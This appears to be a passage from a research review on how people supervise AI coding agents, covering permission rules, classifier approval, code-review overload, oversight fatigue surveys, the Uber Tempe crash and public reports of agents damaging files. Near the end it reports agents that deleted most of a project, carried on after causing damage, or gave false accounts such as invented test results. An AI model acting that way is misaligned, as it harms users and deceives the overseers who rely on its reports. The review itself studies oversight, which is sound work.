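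Many users avoid permission requests by writing rules that let certain commands run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written such a rule. Some of these rules allow any command, and many more allow anything written in a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. For example, a rule that allows all Python programs would also allow one that overwrites a company's invoices.

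Anthropic reports that 5% of users had rules that allow everything and 43% had programming-language rules, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Depending on which it is, between about a quarter and a half of users had a very broad permission in place. Also, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

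These choices affect the 97% figure, because it covers only the requests that users still see. People who have switched off the checks see no requests, so the rate excludes them. A drop in the rate could mean that users had become more careful, or that they had written rules allowing safe commands and now saw mostly doubtful ones.

### Harm under manual and automatic approval

Anthropic also compared how often harm occurred when people approved actions and when its automatic classifier did. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those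 with the classifier.

To compare the two arrangements, one needs the rate among all sessions:

share of sessions with harm found = share flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm.

Anthropic reports only the last term. If its systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones, the 6.3% and 2.4% would correspond to about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful automatic ones. The classifier's advantage disappears if automatic sessions are flagged at least 2.6 times as often as manual ones. There is no evidence that they are, but a system that flags sessions for unusual activity might well flag some because the classifier blocked actions in them.

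Users also chose which arrangement to work under. Those who keep manual approval may be newcomers who make more mistakes, or they may be working on live systems where more can go wrong. Either would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. They may also be more cautious, which would make it look safer than it is.

If the model that grades sessions has the same blind spots as the classifier that approves actions, it will miss the same harmful actions that the classifier lets through. Automatic approval would then look safer than it is, and grading more sessions with the same model wouldn't correct this. People would have to grade a random sample without knowing who or what had approved the actions.

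The result is still consistent with the experiment, in which the classifier did far better than people on the same commands. It is some evidence that automatic approval is no worse in ordinary use, but it can't establish that the risk is less than half as large.

Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. On 22 October it announced that the same default would reach most of its apps the following week. This adds a check for people with very broad permissions, because the classifier sets those permissions aside while it is running. But people who used to read every request no longer see them all. The coding agent returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

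Anthropic could also use the change to better measure the effect of automatic approval, by comparing all sessions from shortly before and after it among people who had never chosen a setting. Those people wouldn't have selected their own form of supervision, and the comparison would include sessions that nobody had flagged.

### Agents that stop often

Many companies limit the burden of supervision by building agents that can take only a few steps on their own. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or on trial. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. In Claude Code, each user instruction sets off around ten actions on average, which is about as many as most of these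 systems allow.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks. An agent that prepares insurance approvals, for example, looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Another agent investigates software failures but can only write reports, so an engineer has to make any changes. These designs give supervisors less to watch for, but the agents also do less for them.

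People also remain the main check on quality. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to judge whether the output was right. The interviewed teams that used a model as a judge sent low-confidence cases to experts and had people examine a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample can reveal errors that the judge would not have escalated.

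Fifteen of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background, and some processed their requests in hourly or overnight batches. A person can review a batch when it suits them. Pan and colleagues asked developers how they had designed their systems but didn't test how many errors the reviewers caught, so their study doesn't show how well people review the work.

The sample came largely from events at Berkeley and the researchers' professional networks. Even if it had been random, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The answers date from July to October 2025, and developers may since have let agents run for longer.

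OpenAI's researchers give their agents much longer tasks, but they also step in often. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents had completed successfully in the previous six months. (The hours are a model's estimate of how long a person would need.) Agents might have completed some of the tasks where people intervened without help, since people sometimes intervene when they don't have to.

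The report doesn't give the length of the interventions. A two-minute correction is well worth making on a task that would take a person six hours, but someone has to notice that the agent needs it. This limits how many agents a researcher can supervise at once, because tasks that need her intervention will fail if she doesn't check on the agent until the end.

By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who did nothing but supervise would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. At the later figure of 5.7 days, she would have about ten minutes.

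Some evidence also suggests that agents save other people's attention. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems had lower attendance in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This is close to what Herbert Simon wanted from an information system, since the agents absorb questions that colleagues used to receive.

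Driverless taxis provide a rare published staffing ratio. In November 2023, shortly after taking its cars off the road, Cruise told CNBC that it had employed about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Its chief executive said that cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, one assistant could in theory serve 33 cars, so Cruise's assistants would have been busy only about half the time. That spare capacity makes sense because a car waiting for help can block a street, whereas a coding agent can usually wait.

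### The load moves to code review

Supervision of a coding agent continues after the session ends, when a colleague reviews the pull request. Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He notes that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. But the code still needs checking, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint inside the company.

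*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this shift at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

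Because developers began using AI in different months, He and colleagues could use a staggered difference-in-differences design. They compare each developer's output before and after she starts using AI, then adjust for the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI didn't change. For example, if she goes from 20 to 26 pull requests a month while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, her output rises by 30% and theirs by 10%. The estimated effect is then an increase of about 18% (1.3 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.18). The method assumes that without AI her output would have followed the same trend as theirs.

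Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. By the main estimate, AI raised output by about 46%, of which about 12% came when a developer first adopted it and the rest built up with use.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted AI, gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute some of AI's growing effect to general changes over time. The comparison group also wasn't entirely free of AI, since 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded use had at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. This would tend to hide part of the effect.

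The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount each reviewer had to read probably more than doubled.

People reviewed 89% of pull requests at the start and 68% at the end. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, overtaking human review soon after the announcement. The percentages make it look as if people put less into reviewing, but the picture changes when they are converted into numbers. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026:

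| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| **All pull requests** | **100** | **310** |

Reviews with comments increased by two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. So reviewers seem to have given about the same amount of visible attention as before, and most of the extra work received either an approval without comment or no human review.

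A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, and one who comments may only be asking for a better variable name. The data contain no reading times, so they can't show how many silent approvals followed a real check.

After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests that people reviewed received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge or closure. This is elapsed time, and the pull request may have spent much of it waiting for someone.

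The company's overall delays eventually eased, but mainly because fewer changes went through careful review. Among pull requests with human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and around 73 hours in 2026. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

### What flat reverts can show

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests at the end of the period than at the start. Their share of a developer's own pull requests also didn't rise after she adopted AI. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since one would expect more reverts if less human review had let many more faulty changes through.

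That conclusion seems right for faults that people notice quickly. If AI-written changes had regularly broken the product within hours, engineers would probably have reverted many of them. The automated reviewers may also have caught many of the faults people used to catch, or human review may never have prevented many reverts.

The number of failures, which is what customers experience, can grow even when the share of pull requests that fail stays constant. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, while all pull requests rose about 1.8 times.

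Rare faults are also hard to detect from the share of pull requests that are reverts. The published averages imply that this share was roughly 3% before the announcement. If serious billing errors doubled from one in 1,000 pull requests to two, and engineers reverted all the faulty pull requests, the share would rise from 3% to 3.1%, which is too small a change to notice among the ordinary monthly variation.

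Engineers can revert a faulty change only after they notice it, and one that charges a customer $49 instead of $50 might go undetected for months. Most of the company's AI-written code was recent when the data ended in April 2026, so some of its faults may not have been found by then. The measure also attributes each revert to the developer who wrote it, not the one whose change was undone. If colleagues always reverted a developer's faulty code, none of those reverts would count against that developer.

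Agents may also make reverts less common by making repairs quicker. An engineer who finds the billing error can have an agent correct it in a few minutes, and the correction counts as a bug fix rather than a revert. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

The researchers did check whether developers who submitted AI-written changes soon had to repair them. Within a week, these developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. The difference between the two increases is negligible, which suggests that the developers were just busier. However, the check can't link a fix to the change that caused the problem, and it misses repairs by other people.

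Code review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, which reverts don't measure. If a third of the changes have been read by no person except their author, and an agent wrote most of them, fewer people will know how the program works when something goes wrong. Karl Deutsch wanted organisations to protect this kind of shared memory with some duplication.

To measure the effect of less review, the company could randomly send some of the changes it would normally approve automatically to careful human reviewers and count the faults they find. It could also track both the reviewed and the automatically approved changes for a year. This would take some of the reviewers' time, but it would reveal missed faults that the revert rate doesn't capture.

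### Other companies and public repositories

The company that He and colleagues studied was unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited budgets and many new projects, so they regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than an average. The effect was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. They also cite a study by Heilman and colleagues of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, which found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most, though people may use AI more in weeks when they have more code to write.

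Studies of public repositories, which He and colleagues also summarise, are less encouraging about code quality. In their own earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, they found a short-lived gain in speed and a lasting increase in the code's complexity. Other researchers found that agents' code is later rewritten more often than people's, and that the extra maintenance falls on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. In a controlled experiment, however, developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI than code written without it.

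Reviewers of public projects accept a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's, though they merge the accepted ones faster. At the company, AI-written pull requests were about as likely to be merged as others but took longer. The acceptance rates may differ because an open-source maintainer can reject a stranger's contribution without explaining why, whereas an employee reviews work that a colleague has promised to deliver. If so, a company's high merge rate may partly reflect how hard it is to reject a colleague's work, and the public rejections may be a better guide to what reviewers think of the code.

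## Surveys and interviews with people who supervise AI

Logs don't record whether a reviewer was tired or whether she read a change before approving it. Researchers can ask her, but her answers depend on what she noticed, remembers and is willing to admit.

### Mental fatigue among US workers

In March 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside published a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies about "AI brain fry", which they define as "mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity". Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it. People described mental fog, headaches and a buzzing feeling. One finance director had spent so long reworking ideas with AI that they could no longer tell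 whether the result made sense, and had to leave it until the next day.

The problem also affects people who aren't programmers. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives rates of 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources, 18% in software engineering and about 9% among managers. The rate in legal departments was 6%, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*. Some of these groups must be small, so the ranking is probably less reliable than the overall rate.

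Workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose jobs involved little. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading and interpreting model-written text as its example of high oversight, as opposed to letting an agent complete administrative tasks. People who said that AI had increased their workload also reported more strain, according to *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* (Help Net Security, 2026).

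People rated their own productivity much higher with two AI tools than with one, and slightly higher again with three, but lower with four. This finding is about the number of tools, not agents, although The Decoder treats it as a limit on multitasking with agents. An engineer running sixteen copies of one coding agent uses a single tool, while someone with a chatbot, an image generator, a transcription program and a writing assistant uses four and may not supervise any agents.

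The survey also found burnout scores 15% lower among people who used AI to take over repetitive work. The researchers distinguish burnout, which is mainly physical and emotional, from the acute fatigue that comes from overtaxing attention and working memory. Axios reports that handing over routine work reduces brain fry too, whereas ITPro reports that it reduces burnout but not necessarily mental fatigue. ITPro's account fits the researchers' distinction better, since an engineer whose agent does the dull parts of her job could feel less worn down by it and still finish the day mentally tired.

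### Whether oversight causes the fatigue

A single survey can't show that oversight makes people tired, because people who oversee a lot of AI may have more demanding jobs anyway. Suppose people in busy jobs rate their fatigue at 4, everyone else rates it at 3, and oversight has no effect. If 70% of the high-oversight group have busy jobs but only 30% of the low-oversight group do, the groups average 3.7 and 3.3, the same 12% difference as in the survey. Researchers can adjust for the demands they ask about, but jobs differ in many other ways. According to The Decoder, fatigue scores were 28% lower among people whose organisations valued work-life balance, a larger difference than the 12% associated with oversight.

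Causation could also run the other way, since a tired person may find the same amount of oversight more demanding and report more of it. Because each person answered all the questions, someone fed up with AI might give negative answers to most of them.

Another problem with the question behind the 14% is that people have to diagnose themselves. A worker exhausted after six meetings and two hours of checking an agent's output has to decide whether AI was the cause. The question also asks whether this has *ever* happened, so one bad afternoon counts as much as exhaustion every day.

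Among the 14% of AI users who reported brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of those who didn't report it. Even if brain fry caused the whole difference, it would account for only about one extra person wanting to leave per hundred AI users.

BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it stands to gain if they decide they need help redesigning jobs, as its researchers recommend. That doesn't make the survey answers false, and a firm that wanted only to promote AI would probably not have chosen to report this result. But BCG's wording is inconsistent. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), it writes that brain fry can increase errors and the intention to quit, whereas in its short summary it writes only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion. Julie Bedard, one of the researchers, called the results an "early warning sign" in CBS News' *Is AI productivity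 prompting burnout?*, and that description seems about right.

A company could test the causal claim by limiting its staff to two agents at once in randomly chosen weeks and asking them every evening of the study how tired they are. Comparing the same people's answers in both kinds of week would control for most differences between jobs.

An earlier study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers about how they thought while using AI. Those who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, which suggests that people check less when they expect the AI to be right. ITPro reports that the study found frequent users' cognitive function had "atrophied", but the study didn't test anyone's mental abilities.

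### More work, taken on willingly

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, relied less on people's memories. From April to December 2025, they studied a US technology company with about 200 employees. They spent two days a week observing work on site and did about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. ITPro reports that the company offered everyone AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them.

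Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Willison (2026), a programmer who recognised the pattern in his own work, quotes the researchers' description of how people kept several jobs going at once. Some wrote code by hand while AI produced an alternative version. Others ran several agents in parallel, or revived long-postponed tasks because AI could now work on them in the background.

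So an agent can reduce the attention each task needs and still increase the total its supervisor has to give. Suppose an engineer used to fix two billing faults a day, at three hours each. With an agent, each fault takes her one hour, so she takes on eight. Fixing all eight by hand would have taken 24 hours, but her working day has still grown from six hours to eight. By Simon's test, the agent has relieved her attention only on the two faults she would have fixed anyway.

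The work also becomes more fragmented. Jack Downey, who builds automation systems at a consulting firm, told CBS News that one AI task might take five seconds, another 50 seconds and another five minutes. He keeps several windows open to work on other parts of the project while he waits. Such short gaps leave little time for anything except supervising another agent.

Ranganathan and Ye had no comparison group without AI, so some of the extra work might have had other causes, such as a new product or a deadline. Fortune (2026) describes the research as still in progress. Eight months at one company is too little evidence for Rogelberg's summary that AI led to burnout and made the workplace less efficient in the long run. Whether the employees were worse off is also unclear, since some of the tasks they revived may have been worth doing.

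### What overseeing an agent consists of

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. They described four kinds of work:

- setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete;
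- planning the task with the agent, often by dividing it into small pieces that they could test separately;
- monitoring the agent while it runs;
- reviewing and correcting the result.

The first two kinds of oversight happen before the agent acts, so a company that counts only approvals and reviews will underestimate the oversight burden. One developer called his file of standing instructions his most important asset and said he constantly improved it. Another sometimes wrote the central piece of code himself because the agent kept missing the point during planning.

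Planning was difficult because developers didn't know how much they had to spell out. One told the agent to use the programming language the project was obviously written in. In the billing example, the engineer would have to realise that "count the day of the change once" leaves open which plan to count it under. That is hard because people rarely notice the assumptions they share with their colleagues.

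Most of the developers rarely monitored an agent live. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting the agent mid-run often failed, and one developer said he had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The engineers talked most about reviewing finished work. They found code harder to understand when they hadn't written it, and one struggled to change something as small as a font size. After each correction, they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. If a review takes 20 minutes and the agent needs three attempts, the engineer spends an hour reading.

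The developers used four shortcuts to save time. They treated the plan as an accurate guide to what the agent did, treated passed tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Mitchell and colleagues cite the first two. One developer delivered a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". He evidently paid attention, but he had little basis for recognising a mistake.

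Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. That confidence is reasonable only if the agents don't tend to miss the same things.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. For a prototype that no customer will use, skimming may be the best use of a developer's time. The interviews can't measure how many faults developers miss when they use each shortcut. The four categories partly reflect the questions, since the researchers asked what people did before, during and after a run. The developers mostly delegated small tasks, so live monitoring may matter more now that agents work for hours.

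### Reviewing code that colleagues' agents wrote

A year later, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) did a much larger study of the end of the process, when a colleague reviews the pull request. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, they interviewed 24 developers and then collected 2,590 survey responses between 29 July and 21 August 2026. They don't name the company they studied, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research there as an intern. The typical respondent reviewed code for six to ten hours a week.

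Of the respondents who answered this question, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees said this was because AI now removes many small faults before a person sees the code, and because people have too much code to read line by line. This suggests that AI makes reviewers' attention go further but that they have also had to ration it.

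Newman and colleagues also asked whether particular problems had become more or less common since colleagues began writing code with AI.

| Problem | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than she wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
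| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| There was too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| The author's changes didn't address the reviewer's comments | 24% | 31% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

Much of the added burden on reviewers is work that code authors used to do. Someone who writes code by hand has to understand it, at least at the time, and can answer a reviewer's questions. If an agent wrote the code and the person submitting it hasn't read it, the reviewer has to work out what it does and why anyone wanted it. One interviewee described trying to coach a colleague's agent through the colleague, who only passed messages between them.

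Reviewers also find it harder to decide how closely to read a change. They used to read code less closely if it came from a colleague whose code usually worked, but a good record means less when they don't know how much of the change the colleague has checked. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as he would an intern's.

When agents describe a change, they readily write the explanations that people used to leave out. But interviewees complained that these descriptions often omit why the author wanted the change. A description can therefore look more complete without saving the reviewer any work.

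Of those who answered, 56% found code review more mentally draining than before, and 24% disagreed. These comparisons rest on roughly 240 to 320 answers each, because the researchers showed each person only some of the questions. Only 9% of the people they emailed gave usable responses. Annoyed reviewers may have been more willing to answer, though the most overloaded may not have had time.

Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that authors ignored review comments and repeated mistakes more often than before, while their survey respondents said that both had become less common. The researchers had recruited most of the interviewees from among the heaviest reviewers, but chose the survey respondents at random. The average load across all developers can therefore look tolerable even if a small group of experienced reviewers carries much of the increase.

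### AI reviewers and other remedies

Among respondents, 78% said that using AI to help them review code had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had improved their speed. Yet people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of code than people who hadn't, and those who used it more often reported no less difficulty than those who used it less.

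The result shows that widespread AI review hasn't solved the problem at this company, but it doesn't show that AI review is useless. Newman and colleagues suggest that reviewers turn to AI because they are overloaded. There was also almost nobody to compare AI users with, since only 1% of all respondents had no experience of AI review.

AI review also creates some additional checking. 54% of respondents said the AI's comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was inadequate after relying on AI.

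When Newman and colleagues asked which two of 14 organisational and workflow strategies helped most, respondents most often chose:

- expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them (27%);
- telling reviewers what the author intended and why (26%);
- writing down unwritten knowledge about the code (19%);
- having management encourage or reward code review (16%).

In a separate question about AI review, the most popular option was again a check before the pull request reaches a colleague. This moves the burden back to the author but may reduce the total. The engineer who asked for the billing fix has already opened the contract, so she can check the 11 June date faster than a colleague who has never seen it. Someone may still have to confirm that she checked it. One engineering manager asks his team to run a review agent before submitting code, then puts the same questions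 to an AI himself to see whether they did.

The votes are better evidence of what reviewers want than of what works, because, as Newman and colleagues point out, a strategy people call helpful isn't necessarily effective. More people voted than had used or seen any of the strategies, so some apparently voted for strategies they had only hoped for.

Respondents rated three ways of managing their attention about equally: concentrating on selected parts of a change, reviewing a narrower area of the code, and spending more time on review. The third doesn't save attention, but it may be the most realistic for a company that wants people to keep reading its code.

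### What people say and what they do

Reviewers say that AI makes them faster and that they can't keep up, and both can be true. If AI cuts the time for each review by 30% but the number of reviews doubles, a reviewer spends 40% more time reviewing. She may also overestimate how much time AI saves her, as the developers in METR's study did when they thought AI had sped them up but it had slowed them down.

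The shift to higher-level review is harder to reconcile with records. At the company He and colleagues studied, most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. The reviewers might have moved on to questions of design, or they might have stopped reading. Newman's respondents reported both more high-level review and less thoroughness, so approvals without comment at a company like this probably include both cases. Asking reviewers to explain a random sample of changes they had just approved would help distinguish the two.

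The interviews also cast doubt on Anthropic's conclusion that experienced users monitor their agents, which it based partly on how often those users interrupt. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed stopped agents too, but usually because a run had gone on too long or the agent had started doing odd things, not because they had been watching throughout. An interruption in a log is therefore weak evidence of continuous monitoring. The two groups may differ, though, since the study included only 17 people and took place before agents routinely ran for as long as they do now.

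Some people in the same study described very careful supervision. One developer said of serious work on a larger system, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Claude Code users approve more than nine in ten permission requests, and the experiment with planted commands suggests that they don't read all of them closely. The developer may be more careful than most, or may have been describing his standards rather than his usual practice. People can also misremember, as pilots did when they recalled confirming evidence that hadn't been there.

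Even records can show opposite trends in how much of agents' work people review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used a language model to help analyse blog posts and Reddit discussions, in which developers called review a bottleneck, a safeguard and a waste of time. They also found that on GitHub, which hosts public software projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, much the same as for code written by people. At He's company, the share without human review rose.

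Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real if more changes are getting a review but each review is becoming more superficial. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had assigned the agent the work. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking her own work. Developers answering a survey may also disagree about this.

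Self-reported errors are the least reliable evidence, because people can report only the mistakes they have noticed. According to The Decoder, people with brain fry reported 39% more major errors than others. But suppose a tired, careful engineer lets ten errors through and later finds eight of them, while a relaxed colleague lets fifteen through and finds two. In a survey, the careful engineer would report four times as many errors as the colleague, despite making fewer.

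## Case reports of failed supervision and the duties law places on supervisors

Accident investigators can compare a supervisor's account with camera footage, phone records and logs, so they don't have to rely on what she noticed, as survey researchers do. From this evidence they can work out which safeguards failed and in what order.

Case reports can't show how often supervision succeeds, however, because investigators start from a known failure. Suppose a newspaper archive contains 20 disasters in which a person had approved the agent's action and five in which nobody had. If the approved actions came from a million runs and the unapproved ones from 100,000, the unapproved runs failed two and a half times as often, even though the archive contains four times as many disasters with approval.

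The archive is also selective. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that public databases record harm only once it becomes public, and that companies worried about their reputations rarely disclose other incidents voluntarily. Dramatic failures are therefore overrepresented, and failures that someone contained in time are mostly missing.

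### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the drive in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

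The operator had to watch the road and the software, with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. She had travelled this route 73 times with the software driving.

Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

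| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Determined that a collision was imminent, and held off braking for one second | Kept looking down |
| About 1 | Continued to hold off braking | Looked up |
| 0.02 | | Began to steer away |

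Uber had built in the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over. When the delay ended, the software could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking would only soften the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the impact, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't. If they had relied on her interview, they might have blamed the tablet's design.

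The NTSB named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. Until about five months before the crash, each car had two operators, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then cut the number to one. The tablet made recording easier, but the operator had to look away from the road to use it, and nobody sat beside her to notice that she was watching a show.

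Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones and dismissed nine of them, so the company knew that some operators used their phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's footage. Her clean disciplinary record and her performance award for the last quarter of 2017 were therefore weak evidence that she had followed the rules.

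Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of how the pedestrian moved, and in 17 of them its braking alone would have avoided hitting her. With that braking disabled, the operator was the only safeguard once Uber's software had failed.

The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the pattern researchers had found in flight simulators. The footage doesn't show why she looked away. She started the show at the beginning of the trip, so she may simply have been breaking a rule she knew nobody enforced. In either case, a supervisor who watched a few minutes of footage each week could have noticed her distraction. When Uber resumed testing, it put the second operator back, left Volvo's braking on, and installed cameras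 that alert the operator and her supervisor when she looks away for several seconds.

Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. To calculate a success rate for human supervision from that number, we would also need to know how many of those trips required the operator to intervene and how often the operator was watching when that happened.

### Agents that damage files

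Failures of coding agents are less serious and much more common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents that overwrote, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without approval.) Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm.

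Zhong and colleagues assigned each report one or more causes. The AI model was a cause in 168 reports, the software that runs it, including its safeguards, in 218, and the user's review in 105, or 36%. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31 the approval request didn't contain enough information for the user to judge the action. Six reports involved both problems.

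A short request can still be uninformative. Someone asked to approve "python3 setup.py" sees a routine command, but approving it allows the script to run whatever it contains. In another example, an agent asked permission to replace one word in a file. The user saw a dense line of shell script, with an option to stop being asked about edits made with the same command.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative approval requests lead people to allow everything. The reports show that people had switched approval off, but give weaker evidence of why. One user disabled protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. That user seems to have wanted a particular job done, and may not have been tired of answering requests.

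The reports also don't show that automatic approval is riskier. It was a cause in 28% of them, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks off. If the same share held for the 13 products in the sample, automatic approval would be only slightly more common in the reports than in ordinary sessions. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different products and periods.

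In the reports that indicate when, if ever, the user noticed the damage, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% never noticed (figures are rounded). The cases that users never noticed came from security researchers and mostly involved secretly copied passwords and keys. The real share of damage noticed late or never is probably higher, since unnoticed damage mostly goes unreported. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results.

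Late discovery matters less if the user can undo the damage, but in 40% of the cases with a known outcome, at least some of it could not be undone. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects. In the other three, the agent left the changes in place because they appeared to fit the task. The user can still reject them in her final review, but she has to catch the errors that look most reasonable.

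### Late discovery and too much to read

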